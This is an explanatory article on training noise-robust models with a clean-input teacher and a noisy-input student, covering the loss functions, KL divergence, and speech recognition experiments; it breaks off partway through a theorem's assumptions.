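# Training AI systems to behave consistently when their inputs are noisy, incomplete or tampered with

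## How inputs get damaged and how a clean-input teacher trains a noisy-input student

Clean-to-noisy training teaches a machine-learning model to respond to a damaged input as it would to the undamaged original. One model, the teacher, receives a clean image, recording or text. A second model, the student, receives a damaged copy and learns to reproduce the teacher's response. After training, the developers discard the teacher and use only the student. Researchers have tried this method on speech recognisers, image classifiers, language models and robots.

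A classifier that correctly reads a sharp photograph of a 30 speed limit sign may report 80 if the camera shook, because the blur closes the open side of the 3. If a running tap drowns out the end of "fifteen" in the spoken request "set a timer for fifteen minutes", the timer may run for fifty. *EchoDistill* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case from an audio-language model, which takes in sound and a written question and answers in text. The speaker in the recording ends by declaring that there is never going to be peace in the area. With noise over the recording, the model answered that the speaker believes peace will always be a possibility. The answer is fluent and gives no sign that the decisive word was lost. The researchers picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

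### Kinds of damage

Random corruption arises without regard to the model. For images, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, list sensor noise in low light, blur from movement or bad focus, compression, and weather such as rain and snow. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned such damage into a standard test, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five severities to pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The quantity of interest is an average. If $f$ is the classifier, $x$ a clean image, $y$ its correct label and $c$ a corruption from the set $C$, robustness to random corruption is

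$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\Pr_{(x,y)}(f(c(x))=y)\big].$$

Adversarial corruption is a small change that somebody chooses, within a stated limit $\varepsilon$, to make the model err as badly as possible. Here the quantity of interest is a maximum, the worst loss over all permitted changes $\delta$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong answers. An average can look fine while the maximum is terrible, because random noise seldom happens to point in the one direction that hurts. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack.

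Missing input is damage that removes content, such as masked pixels, a blocked camera or words left out of a transcript. The line between missing input and noise is not sharp, because a loud enough noise hides a word about as thoroughly as deleting it would.

For sound, the usual measure of severity is the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}},$$

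where the power $P$ is the mean of the squared sample values. At 30 dB the signal has a thousand times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at -10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the signal, or roughly 3.2 times its amplitude. To build a training example at a chosen level, one multiplies the noise by $\sqrt{P_{\text{signal}}/(P_{\text{noise}}\cdot 10^{\mathrm{SNR}/10})}$ and adds it to the clean recording. Luo and colleagues did this kind of mixing at seven levels from -10 to 30 dB. The ratio is an average over the recording, though, and it does not tell whether the answer survived. A door slamming over the word "never" can reverse the meaning of a recording that is otherwise nearly silent.

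### Three training recipes and their losses

In what follows, $x$ is the clean input, $x'$ is the damaged version, $y$ is the correct answer and $f_\theta$ is the model, whose parameters $\theta$ training adjusts. For classification, the penalty $\ell$ is usually the cross-entropy, which for a single correct answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer.

The plainest remedy is **noise augmentation**, ordinary training on damaged inputs with the correct answers:

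$$L_{\text{aug}}=\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big).$$

Training a model directly on damaged inputs requires no teacher, but it can make the model worse on clean inputs, so trainers often leave some of the inputs undamaged.

A **consistency loss** compares the model's outputs on two views of one input:

$$L_{\text{cons}}=\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\alpha\,D\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big).$$

$D$ is a distance measure and $\alpha$ sets its weight. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016) used this loss with a copy of each image that had independent Gaussian noise added to every pixel. The correct label is used only with the clean image, so the damaged copy affects training only through $D$.

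In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) compared training with a consistency loss to augmentation on damaged images alone, using photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. With Gaussian noise, augmentation did better near the one noise level they had singled out as realistic and worse at other levels. Badly chosen settings also hurt augmentation far more. They note that the comparison is slightly unfair to augmentation because the consistency loss processes two images per step and so uses twice the raw data. Doubling the number of passes for augmentation improved its best result only marginally.

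The consistency loss has a soft spot. Both outputs come from the same changing model, so training can shrink the distance by making the clean output vaguer as well as by making the damaged output sharper. Only the label term resists this. **Clean-to-noisy training** removes the possibility by taking the clean output from a teacher $f_\phi$ whose parameters stay frozen:

$$L_{\text{c2n}}=\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,D\big(f_\phi(x),f_\theta(x')\big).$$

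The first term is noise augmentation, and the second pulls the student's response to the damaged input towards the teacher's response to the clean one. Without the first term, training needs no labels, only pairs of clean and damaged inputs, which developers mostly create by damaging clean data themselves. The teacher need not be a bigger or better model. Luo and colleagues used a frozen copy of the student from before this training, so the teacher's only advantage was the clean recording.

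### Soft targets, hidden features and the two directions of KL divergence

Training one model on another's outputs is called knowledge distillation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to give a small model, which takes less compute to run, the accuracy of a large model or of many models averaged together. They trained the small model on the large one's probabilities, which they called soft targets. Unlike a hard label, which gives only the right class, soft targets also include a probability for each wrong class. For example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

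These small probabilities carry information about which things resemble which, but they are too close to zero to influence training much. Hinton and colleagues therefore softened them with a temperature $T$. If $z_i$ is the raw score, or logit, of class $i$, its probability is

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Suppose a model looking at a handwritten 2 gives a probability of $10^{-6}$ to a 3 and $10^{-9}$ to a 7. At a temperature of 20, and ignoring the other digits, the probabilities of a 2, a 3 and a 7 become 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19, so the training signal now clearly shows the resemblance to a 3. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained normally made 146. When Hinton and colleagues also trained the smaller network to match the large network's soft targets at that temperature, it made 74 errors. They also found that including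 the correct labels in training helps, usually with a low weight.

A student can match something other than the final answer. Hong, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Student-Teacher Learning from Clean Inputs to Noisy Inputs*, studied a loss on hidden features, the lists of numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. In their two-layer version the distance term is

$$\lambda\sum_i\big\|\sigma(W_1(x_i+\epsilon_i))-\sigma(\widetilde W_1x_i)\big\|^2,$$

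where $\epsilon_i$ is the noise on example $i$, $W_1$ and $\widetilde W_1$ are the first-layer weights of student and teacher, and $\sigma$ is the network's activation function. Matching outputs constrains the student only on the task at hand. Matching features constrains it in much more detail, which suits an encoder, the part of a model that turns an input into an embedding for other programs to use. It also requires that the two sets of features have the same shape, or some layer to translate between them. Hong and colleagues gave teacher and student identical architectures and so needed no translation.

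For outputs that are probabilities, the usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $q$ for the teacher's distribution over answers $a$ and $p$ for the student's,

$$\text{forward KL: }\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)},\qquad \text{reverse KL: }\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Forward KL differs from the cross-entropy with soft targets only by a constant that depends on the teacher, so minimising either trains the same student. Swapping the teacher and student in forward KL gives reverse KL, and the two values can differ greatly. If the teacher gives 99% to a 3 and 1% to an 8 while the student gives 50% to each, the forward KL is 0.64 and the reverse KL is 1.61 (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms). Forward KL penalises the student for giving too little probability to an answer that has some probability under the teacher,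 while reverse KL penalises it for giving probability to an answer that has almost none. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of language models that act as their own teachers, describes forward KL as pushing the student to cover all of the teacher's modes (its separate clusters of likely answers) and reverse KL as pushing it to settle on one.

For noise, where one image is plainly the original, Laermann and colleagues used the clean output as the first argument of the loss. For rotations, where either version could equally serve as the reference, they found that averaging the loss over both argument orders worked better.

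### Consistency is not accuracy

All the distance terms above reward consistency, meaning agreement between the outputs on the clean and damaged versions, whether or not those outputs are correct. A program that answers "8" to every picture is perfectly consistent, but if all ten digits are equally common, it is right only a tenth of the time.

The usual measures of consistency cannot detect predictions that are consistently wrong. Wang and colleagues describe the flip rate, which counts how often the prediction changes from one frame to the next in a sequence of increasingly corrupted frames, without using the correct label. Luo and colleagues warn that predictions can also score well on their own agreement measure because they "may agree while both are wrong". In their results on questions about everyday sounds, a method that suppresses noise inside one model's internal representations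 raised the agreement between clean and noisy answers from 70.42% to 77.16%, but accuracy on the noisy recordings fell from 63.50% to 59.83%.

An answer can be right on one version of an input and wrong on the other only if the two answers differ, so the gap between clean and noisy accuracy is never larger than the rate of disagreement. With perfect consistency, the two accuracies are equal, whether high or low.

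To measure progress in accuracy itself, Luo and colleagues compute the share of the clean-to-noisy gap that a method closes:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{A^{\text{after}}_{\text{noisy}}-A^{\text{before}}_{\text{noisy}}}{A^{\text{before}}_{\text{clean}}-A^{\text{before}}_{\text{noisy}}}\times100\%.$$

One of their models scored 76.56% on clean audio and 59.33% at -10 dB, and training raised the noisy score to 62.94%, closing about 21% of the gap. Unlike raw percentage points, this measure allows comparisons between tasks of different difficulty. It becomes unstable when the noise does little harm, because the gap, which is the denominator, is then close to zero. It also uses clean accuracy as the ceiling, which is often unreasonable for a model that receives only noisy inputs.

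### The averaged teacher

Many clean inputs can produce the same damaged one. The teacher sees the original, but the student sees only the damaged version, so it has to give a single response for all the possible originals. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove which response is best. They study a language model whose teacher has a worked solution in its prompt, but the same proof applies when the information hidden from the student is the clean input.

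Let $q(a\mid x)$ be the teacher's probability for answer $a$ on the clean input, $p(a\mid x')$ the student's on the damaged one, and $P(x\mid x')$ the probability that $x$ was the original, given $x'$. Define the averaged teacher as

$$\bar q(a)=\mathbb{E}_{x\mid x'}\big[q(a\mid x)\big].$$

The average forward KL that the student incurs on $x'$ expands into

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\mid x'}\Big[\sum_a q(a\mid x)\log q(a\mid x)\Big]-\sum_a\bar q(a)\log p(a\mid x').$$

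The first part does not involve the student. The second equals $H(\bar q)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p)$, where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. So the whole loss is

$$\underbrace{H(\bar q)-\mathbb{E}_{x\mid x'}\big[H(q(\cdot\mid x))\big]}_{\text{fixed}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p)}_{\text{training can remove}}.$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the best student reproduces $\bar q$ and its remaining loss is the fixed part. This part is the conditional mutual information between the teacher's answer and the clean input given the damaged one. It measures how much the teacher's answer depends on information that the student cannot recover.

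Go back to the road sign. Suppose that, among all the digits which blur into one particular smudge, 60% were a 3 and 40% were an 8, and that the teacher, with the sharp picture, is certain and correct each time. The averaged teacher is 60/40. A certain teacher has zero entropy, so the fixed part is

$$-0.6\ln0.6-0.4\ln0.4=0.673\text{ nats}.$$

No amount of training removes it. A student that imitates the teacher's confidence does worse: one that gives 90% to the 3 incurs 0.984 nats, of which 0.311 is its own fault. (A large student can memorise which smudge in the training set came from which digit and push the training loss lower. It gains nothing on new smudges.)

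Under reverse KL, the best student is instead a normalised geometric mean of the teacher's distributions. With a fully certain teacher the loss is infinite whatever the student does, so this example uses a teacher that gives 99% to the right digit and 1% to the other. The best student under forward KL still gives about 60% to the 3. Under reverse KL it gives 71%, rising to 94% if the teacher's doubt shrinks to one in a million. The more confident the teacher is, the more the reverse KL student overstates the probability of the more common digit. If the loss is squared distance between features, the best student produces the mean of the teacher's embeddings, but a point halfway between the embeddings of a 3 and an 8 may not correspond to any digit.

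If the teacher's probabilities on clean inputs are accurate, and the damage depends only on the clean input, then the averaged teacher's probability $\bar q(y)$ is the true probability of $y$ given $x'$. Noise augmentation with unlimited labelled data converges to the same probability, so a clean teacher does not improve the best predictions a student can make. It can help the student reach them with less data, because a soft target holds more information per example than a label and makes the training steps less erratic.

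The best possible accuracy is 60% on the smudges and 100% on the sharp pictures, so a student that starts at 50% can close at most 20% of the gap. A low gap-closed figure may therefore reflect weak training or a low limit on achievable accuracy, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

The fixed part vanishes only when the teacher gives the same output for every clean input that could have produced the damaged one. For example, many different sharp photographs could produce the same blurred photograph of a dog. If the teacher answers "dog" with the same confidence for all of them, the student can match it exactly. A student can therefore be fully consistent with an informative teacher only when the answer can still be recovered from the damaged input.

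### From privileged information to generalized distillation

The idea of a teacher that is better informed, rather than larger, is older than modern distillation. In 2009 Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist proposed learning with privileged information, which is available during training but never when the system is in use. In the standard example, a program learns to judge from biopsy images whether tissue is cancerous, and during training it also has an oncologist's written report on each image. Robert and Qader trace today's self-teaching language models to this proposal. Hossain and colleagues connect these models with a problem from sequential decision-making called the imitation gap, which is the performance lost when a student copies actions that depended on information it cannot see.

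*Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou, Vapnik et al., 2015) combined this line of work with Hinton's in a method called generalized distillation. The method trains a teacher on the privileged inputs, computes its soft targets, and trains a student on the ordinary inputs with a weighted mixture of those soft targets and the true labels. It is equivalent to Hinton's distillation when both models receive the same input and the student is much simpler, and to clean-to-noisy training when the privileged input is a clean copy of the ordinary one.

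Lopez-Paz and colleagues simulated a clean-input teacher training a noisy-input student, and distillation barely helped. Each clean input was a list of 50 random numbers, labeled by which side of a plane it fell on, and the student received the list with noise of equal power added (0 dB). With 200 training examples, the teacher scored 90% on clean inputs, a student trained on labels alone scored 68%, and the distilled student scored 70%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Lopez-Paz and colleagues attributed this to the clean inputs containing no information about the noise. The possible gain was also limited. Even a student that knew the plane exactly would be right only 75% of the time, because noise this strong moves a quarter of the inputs across it, so distillation could have closed at most 7 of the 22 percentage points between the label-trained student and the teacher.

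Real images gave better results. When the teacher received handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels and the student received the same digits shrunk to 7 by 7, distillation improved accuracy significantly with 300 or 500 training examples, but helped less as the number of examples grew. In the test on small colour photographs with added noise, the teacher was trained on 300 labelled images and then supplied soft targets for all 50,000 images in the training set. The student did significantly better with these targets than one trained on the labels alone. Distillation on just the 300 labelled images did not help the student.

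## Speech recognisers trained on paired clean and noisy recordings

In the photograph experiment by Lopez-Paz and colleagues, a clean-input teacher helped only when it supplied targets for images without labels. Developers of speech recognisers nearly always have recordings without transcripts, because recording speech is cheap and transcribing it is expensive. This is a large part of why speech recognition was the first field to use clean-to-noisy training at scale.

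The usual score for a recogniser is the word error rate, which compares its output with a correct transcript:

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{\text{substitutions}+\text{deletions}+\text{insertions}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}}.$$

If somebody says "set a timer for fifteen minutes" and the recogniser writes "set timer for fifty minutes", it has deleted one word and substituted another. Two errors in six words give a word error rate of 33%. Both errors count equally, although only the wrong number changes the length of the timer. Inserted words also count as errors and can push the rate above 100%. Speech researchers often quote relative reductions, in which a fall of 5 percentage points from 20% to 15% is a 25% reduction.

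### Matching the teacher frame by frame

The recognisers of the 2010s cut a recording into short overlapping frames, typically one starting every 10 milliseconds. For each frame, a neural network assigned a probability to each of several thousand senones, which are parts of speech sounds in the context of neighbouring sounds. A decoder combined these probabilities with a language model to find the most likely words.

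To train such a network in the ordinary way, developers need to know which senone each frame contains, and they find out by fitting a transcript to the recording. Li, Seltzer and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Domain Adaptation via Teacher-Student Learning*, did without the transcript. They started the student as an exact copy of the teacher, gave the teacher the clean recording and the student the noisy copy, and adjusted only the student to minimise

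$$-\sum_f\sum_i P_T(s_i\mid x_f)\,\log P_S(s_i\mid x'_f),$$

where $f$ counts frames, $s_i$ is the $i$-th senone, and $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the probabilities from teacher and student. This is forward KL without the part that depends only on the teacher. The formula contains no words, so any clean recording will do, whether or not anyone has transcribed it. Somebody still has to transcribe the speech that trains the teacher in the first place.

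Developers usually make the noisy copy by computer, adding recorded noise at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio. They can also add echo by filtering the speech with a room impulse response, which describes how a single click would sound in a given room.

The two copies must line up in time because the formula compares frame $f$ of one with frame $f$ of the other. If the noisy copy started 50 milliseconds late, the student would learn to predict the sound five frames later, which is often a different one. Mixing by computer keeps the timing exact, but recording on site does not. *The third 'CHiME' speech separation and recognition challenge* (Barker, Marxer and colleagues, 2016) describes recording each speaker with a headset microphone and a tablet at once, and the two recorders drifted apart by up to about 20 milliseconds. Having someone read the sentence twice, once in a quiet room and once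 in a café, wouldn't work because nobody repeats a sentence with the same timing.

### Early results

Markov and Matsui (2016), in *Robust Speech Recognition using Generalized Distillation Framework*, tested the method on Aurora2, a collection of spoken digits with clean and noisy versions of each training recording. Their teacher, trained only on clean speech, had a word error rate of 0.33% on clean digits and 11.24% averaged over all test conditions. A network trained on the noisy recordings with correct labels averaged 5.18%. Adding the teacher's soft targets, weighted 0.8 to the labels' 0.2, lowered this to 4.65%, a relative reduction of 10.2%. Markov and Matsui chose the best weight and temperature using the test results, so the true gain is probably a little smaller.

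Recognising digits is an easy task. Li and colleagues instead used requests that people had spoken to Microsoft's assistant Cortana. They trained a teacher on 375 hours of transcribed audio and made noisy copies at signal-to-noise ratios of 5 to 20 dB. They also tested on CHiME-3, a set of newspaper sentences that people read aloud on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and beside busy streets.

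| Training | Original Cortana audio | Cortana with added noise | CHiME-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: 375 hours, transcribed | 15.62% | 18.80% | 23.16% |
| Noise augmentation: 375 hours, transcribed | 16.58% | 17.34% | 24.51% |
| Student: 375 hours of pairs | 15.32% | 16.66% | 23.67% |
| Student: 3,400 hours of pairs | 15.17% | 16.11% | 19.89% |

When trained on the same number of hours, the student outperformed a model trained with noise augmentation by about 4% relative on the noisy Cortana audio. With 3,400 hours, it closed 85% of the gap between the teacher's results on noisy and original audio. On CHiME-3, which differed from the training data in microphones, speaking style and noise, training on 375 hours of pairs gave no improvement over the teacher, but training on the larger set did.

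The student also beat its teacher on the original audio, partly because some of the "clean" Cortana recordings were already noisy. Li and colleagues couldn't explain why the student was slightly better even above 35 dB. Adding correct labels to the soft targets didn't improve their results, unlike in Hinton's original experiments.

Mošner, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Noise Robustness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, used 8,000 hours of speech at Amazon, 800 of them transcribed. They simulated echoing rooms and mixed in music and audio from videos at 0 to 30 dB. When each method used 800 hours, the student's relative error rate was only 2 to 3% lower than that of a model trained with noise augmentation. The student's advantage grew when they added untranscribed speech. On simulated noise, a student trained on 4,800 hours of pairs made 26.1% fewer errors than the teacher, compared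 with 17.2% fewer for a student trained on 800 hours. However, the larger run also used a temperature and a selection of teacher scores that had worked better in tuning.

Increasing the training data to the full 8,000 hours made the results slightly worse. Mošner and colleagues suggest that they had run out of distinct noise recordings, or that the teacher's mistakes had begun to matter, but they tested neither explanation. They also did not try having the teacher transcribe the clean recordings and using those transcripts as ordinary labels, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on soft targets.

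Their best system made 10.1% fewer errors than its teacher on the clean test set, 28.7% fewer on simulated noise and 19.6% fewer on a "realistic" set, for which they played speech and noise through loudspeakers in a real room. The last round of training used 800 hours of transcribed noisy speech. Before it, the reductions were 6.5%, 26.1% and 18.6%, so training on the pairs produced nearly all of the gain on noisy speech.

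### Keeping only the teacher's top scores

Mošner and colleagues' teacher gave 3,010 probabilities per frame. At 100 frames a second, 8,000 hours of speech would produce almost nine trillion numbers, most of them close to zero. They therefore kept only the $k$ highest scores and rescaled them to sum to one:

$$q'_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j\in K}\exp(z_j/T)}\ \text{ if } i\in K,\qquad q'_i=0\ \text{ otherwise},$$

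where $z_i$ is the score of senone $i$, $T$ the temperature and $K$ the set of the $k$ highest-scoring senones. Their preferred setting was $k=20$ and $T=2$, which cuts the storage by a factor of about 150.

The selection also changes what the student learns. Suppose the right senone leads each of the 3,009 others by 15 points. It gets 99.9% of the probability at a temperature of 1, 38% at 2 and less than 1% at 5, because thousands of irrelevant senones each take a small share. Keeping only the top 20 restores it to 99% at a temperature of 2, but only to 51% at 5. Real scores are less uniform, but the experiments showed a similar pattern. Without selection, a temperature of 5 made the student worse than a model trained with noise augmentation. At a temperature of 1, keeping as few as five scores made no significant difference. Markov and Matsui also got their best results at a temperature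 of 1, far below the 20 that Hinton and colleagues used to classify ten digits.

### Matching internal features

Newer recognisers often output pieces of words directly and consider every possible timing of the transcript during training, so they have no senone probabilities to copy. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy Disentanglement with Tri-stage Training for Noise-Robust Speech Recognition*, match internal features instead. Their system, NoisyD-CT, starts from a recogniser trained on clean speech. A frozen copy of its encoder acts as the teacher and turns the clean recording into features $h$. The student's encoder processes the noisy copy, and a small added module splits the result into a speech part $\tilde h$ and a noise part. The training loss is

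$$L=L_{\text{ASR}}+0.3\,L_{\text{CON}}+L_{\text{R}}.$$

$L_{\text{ASR}}$ is the ordinary recognition loss, which does need transcripts. $L_{\text{CON}}$, the alignment loss, is the mean squared difference between $h$ and $\tilde h$. $L_{\text{R}}$ requires the speech and noise parts together to be enough to rebuild the noisy features, which keeps the module from discarding information. Some training pairs contain the same clean recording twice, which discourages the module from removing useful detail from clean speech. After training, the system keeps only the student's encoder, the module's speech branch and the decoder.

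Chen and colleagues trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, with noise from CHiME-4, which reuses the CHiME-3 recordings. Their baseline was an ordinary recogniser of similar size, trained by noise augmentation on the same data. With 360 hours of clean speech and 360 hours of noisy copies, the baseline's error on clean test recordings was 7.9%. At 15 dB, NoisyD-CT lowered the error from 10.9% to 8.1%, closing 93% of the gap between the baseline's errors on noisy and clean speech. It lowered the error from 18.0% to 15.8% at 0 dB, or 22% of the gap, and from 33.2% to 32.0% at -5 dB, or 5%. The error on clean speech hardly changed. Heavier noise makes more words unrecoverable, which may be why NoisyD-CT closed less of the gap at lower decibel levels.

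How much does the alignment loss contribute? No experiment removes it alone. The nearest comparison keeps the alignment loss and the speech branch but drops the noise branch and $L_{\text{R}}$. These are word error rates after training with 100 hours of clean speech and 100 of noisy copies:

| System | -5 dB | 0 dB | 5 dB | 10 dB | 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 43.5% | 24.7% | 16.0% | 12.5% | 10.9% |
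| Speech branch and alignment loss | 42.6% | 23.3% | 14.6% | 10.9% | 9.3% |
| Full NoisyD-CT | 41.8% | 22.2% | 13.5% | 10.2% | 9.0% |

The reduced version achieves a little under two thirds of the average improvement. Some of that could come from the extra layers or from training in stages rather than from the loss. Staging alone probably doesn't explain it, because a similar schedule raised the baseline's average error from 21.5% to 22.0%. In another variant, Chen and colleagues left both extra losses out of the final stage and the recognition loss out of the stage before it. The average error was about one point higher than the full system's. This suggests that the alignment loss may help, but the variant changed two things at once.

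### Whether larger training sets have replaced pairs

Li and colleagues' 3,400 hours of training data seemed large in 2017, but later systems have used far more. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* says Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, was trained on 680,000 hours, and attributes its resistance to background chatter to the variety of that data. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, also lists massive and diverse data as a powerful way to make recognisers robust.

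NoisyD-CT had word error rates of 26.1% to 38.3% on the real CHiME-4 recordings, depending on the location. In *Mega-ASR*, Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026) report 5.65% for Whisper large-v3 and 4.66% for Qwen3-ASR, another large recogniser. The comparison is uneven because Chen and colleagues trained a small model on audiobooks and used no separate language model. Still, the gap is wide enough that it is hard to justify training a recogniser on a few hundred hours of paired recordings when a large one is available.

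Heavy noise and strong echo still cause errors in large recognisers. In Xie and colleagues' tests at 0 dB, error rates were 34.7% for Whisper large-v3, 24.0% for Qwen3-ASR and 62.4% for GPT-4o's transcription model. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) found that room echo raised the error rates of five sizes of Whisper by between 2.31 and 15.50 percentage points, and that the largest model had the smallest increase.

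Further training on noisy speech still helps. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-ASR on speech with simulated damage, paired with correct transcripts, and lowered its error rate at 0 dB from 24.0% to 19.8%. On the real CHiME-4 recordings, where the error rate was already low, it fell from 4.66% to 4.41%. The training slightly harmed recognition of clean speech, so they added a small classifier that sends clean recordings to the original model. The benefit can be much larger in languages with little training data. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) reports that noise-aware training cut the error rate of Whisper large-v3 from 79.91% to 41.37% in tests on Javanese and Sundanese.

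These gains came from training on transcribed noisy speech, without a clean teacher. They are evidence that large recognisers still benefit from noise training, but they don't show whether a teacher would improve results further. The early experiments suggest that it would add a few per cent with equal hours of training data, and more where developers have plenty of untranscribed clean speech. A fair test would be to train one large recogniser on the same noisy recordings with and without the teacher's targets.

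### Simulated noise and real noise

Nearly all the training pairs above were simulated. CHiME-3 allows an unusually direct check on simulation, because each real test recording has a simulated version. The same person read the same sentence in a soundproof booth, and the organisers mixed this reading with noise estimated from the real recording, at the same signal-to-noise ratio. *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches* (Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) reports that the standard recogniser had an error rate of 21.5% on the simulated test recordings and 33.4% on the real ones.

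The noise and its level were matched, and Vincent and colleagues attribute most of the difference in error rates to the test speakers, who were less intelligible in noisy places than in the booth. A separate group of development speakers was about equally intelligible in both, and error rates on their speech were much closer (14.3% simulated, 16.1% real). Each group had only four people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The simulation also left out echoes and microphone failures.

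People change how they talk when it is loud around them. In *The impact of the Lombard effect on audio and visual speech recognition*, Marxer, Barker and colleagues (2018) describe this Lombard effect as a reflex that makes speech easier to understand in noise but probably harms recognisers not designed for it. Barker and colleagues suspect that their speakers raised their voices beside the road and spoke quietly and confidentially on the bus, with other passengers close by.

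Chen and colleagues' results fit that suspicion. With noise added by computer, the bus was the easiest of the four locations at every noise level. In the real recordings it was the hardest, with a baseline error rate of 39.6%, and the street was the easiest, at 29.2%. Vibration on the bus may also have disturbed the equipment. NoisyD-CT's relative improvement on real recordings ranged from 3% on the bus to 10.6% on the street, compared with up to 25.7% in simulation. Talking style can't fully explain the gap, though. Mošner and colleagues' gain also fell, from 28.7% on simulated noise to 19.6% in a real room, even though the speech there was played through loudspeakers and so didn't get louder when the music did.

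Simulated noise is nevertheless good training material. Vincent and colleagues cite a CHiME-3 entry whose error rose by only 3 to 4% relative when all the real recordings were left out of training. *NOPE-HYPE* (2026), which trained Whisper and another large model on 50 hours of English–Hindi speech, found simulated noise about as useful as noise from 12 real environments, and both better than plain random noise. For classrooms, where privacy rules make recordings scarce, *RealClass* (2025) found that simulated lessons trained a recogniser about as well as real ones, and that combining the two worked better.

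Real pairs seem to help more per recording than simulated ones. When Li and colleagues adapted their Cortana model to CHiME-3, about 2,000 real pairs gave an error rate of 15.88%, and about 7,000 simulated pairs gave 15.73%. Using both reduced the error rate to 13.77%, and adding recordings from the other microphones reduced it to 12.99%, 44% below the teacher's 23.16%.

Adding noise by computer can't teach a student model how people raise their voices in noisy places, because both copies contain speech recorded in a quiet room. Pairs from a headset and a distant microphone do capture this change, but the teacher's targets may be less accurate if its training data didn't include such speech. Training on Lombard speech, the kind people produce in noise, seems to help. *Investigating the Lombard Effect Influence on End-to-End Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2019) cites earlier work in which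 recognisers trained and tested on noisy Lombard speech outperformed those trained and tested on noisy ordinary speech.

A poor simulation can also make a good recogniser worse. Li and colleagues wanted to adapt a model to children's speech. Because an adult and a child can't speak in perfect sync, the researchers imitated children's voices by shifting the frequencies of adult recordings upwards. They trained on the results that a classifier accepted as children's speech, which were only 6.8% of the total. When the teacher model's training data included only men, the larger set of pairs reduced the error on girls' speech from 39.05% to 21.19% and on boys' speech from 34.16% to 31.89%. When the teacher's training data already included women and children, the same method reduced the error on girls' speech from 18.38% to 16.65% but raised it on boys' speech from 22.98% to 29.20%.

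## Controlled experiments on when a clean teacher helps a noisy student

The same method improved recognition of boys' speech with one teacher and harmed it with another, and a speech experiment involves too many factors to show why. Hong and colleagues studied the question in fully controlled experiments, adding Gaussian noise to artificial data and small photographs and changing one factor at a time. They also proved theorems about networks simple enough to analyse.

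Their students learn from the correct answers and from the teacher's hidden features together. The loss is

$$L=\sum_i\ell\big(f(x_i+\epsilon_i),y_i\big)+\lambda D_{\text{features}},$$

where the first term is the error on noisy inputs and $D_{\text{features}}$ is the squared feature distance introduced earlier.

Deeper networks add one such distance for each hidden layer the student has to match. Setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves plain noise augmentation, so the natural baseline is a student trained on the labels alone.

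### The best response to a noisy number

Suppose the input is a single number $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct answer is $y=bx$. The teacher sees $x$, multiplies it by $b$ and is always right. The student sees $x$ plus independent noise of variance 0.25 and multiplies what it sees by some weight $w$. Its average squared error is

$$(w-b)^2+0.25\,w^2.$$

The first part of the error comes from using a different weight from the teacher's, and the second comes from noise that the student passes on to its answer. A student that copies the teacher's weight has an error of $0.25b^2$. The best weight is $b/(1+0.25)=0.8b$, which gives an error of $0.04b^2+0.16b^2=0.2b^2$. Shrinking the weight helps because a large noisy input is probably large partly because of the noise. If $x$ is Gaussian, the best student's answer is also the mean of the teacher's possible answers, which corresponds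 to the averaged teacher for probabilities.

Training on the teacher's features doesn't make the student copy the teacher's weights. Suppose the teacher works in two steps, multiplying by $a$ to get a hidden feature and then by $c$ to get the answer, with $ca=b$. A student trained to reproduce the feature $ax$ from the noisy input learns to multiply by $0.8a$, by the same calculation as before. Its best second step is then to multiply by $c$, so the two steps together multiply by $0.8b$. With unlimited data, a student trained on the labels alone also reaches $0.8b$, so here the teacher makes no difference to the final result.

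### Training to the end removes the benefit

Theorem 2 in the study extends this to inputs with many numbers. It assumes that

- the student is a linear network, meaning one without activation functions, and the loss is squared error;
- there are at least as many training examples as numbers in each input, and the noisy inputs span every direction of the input space;
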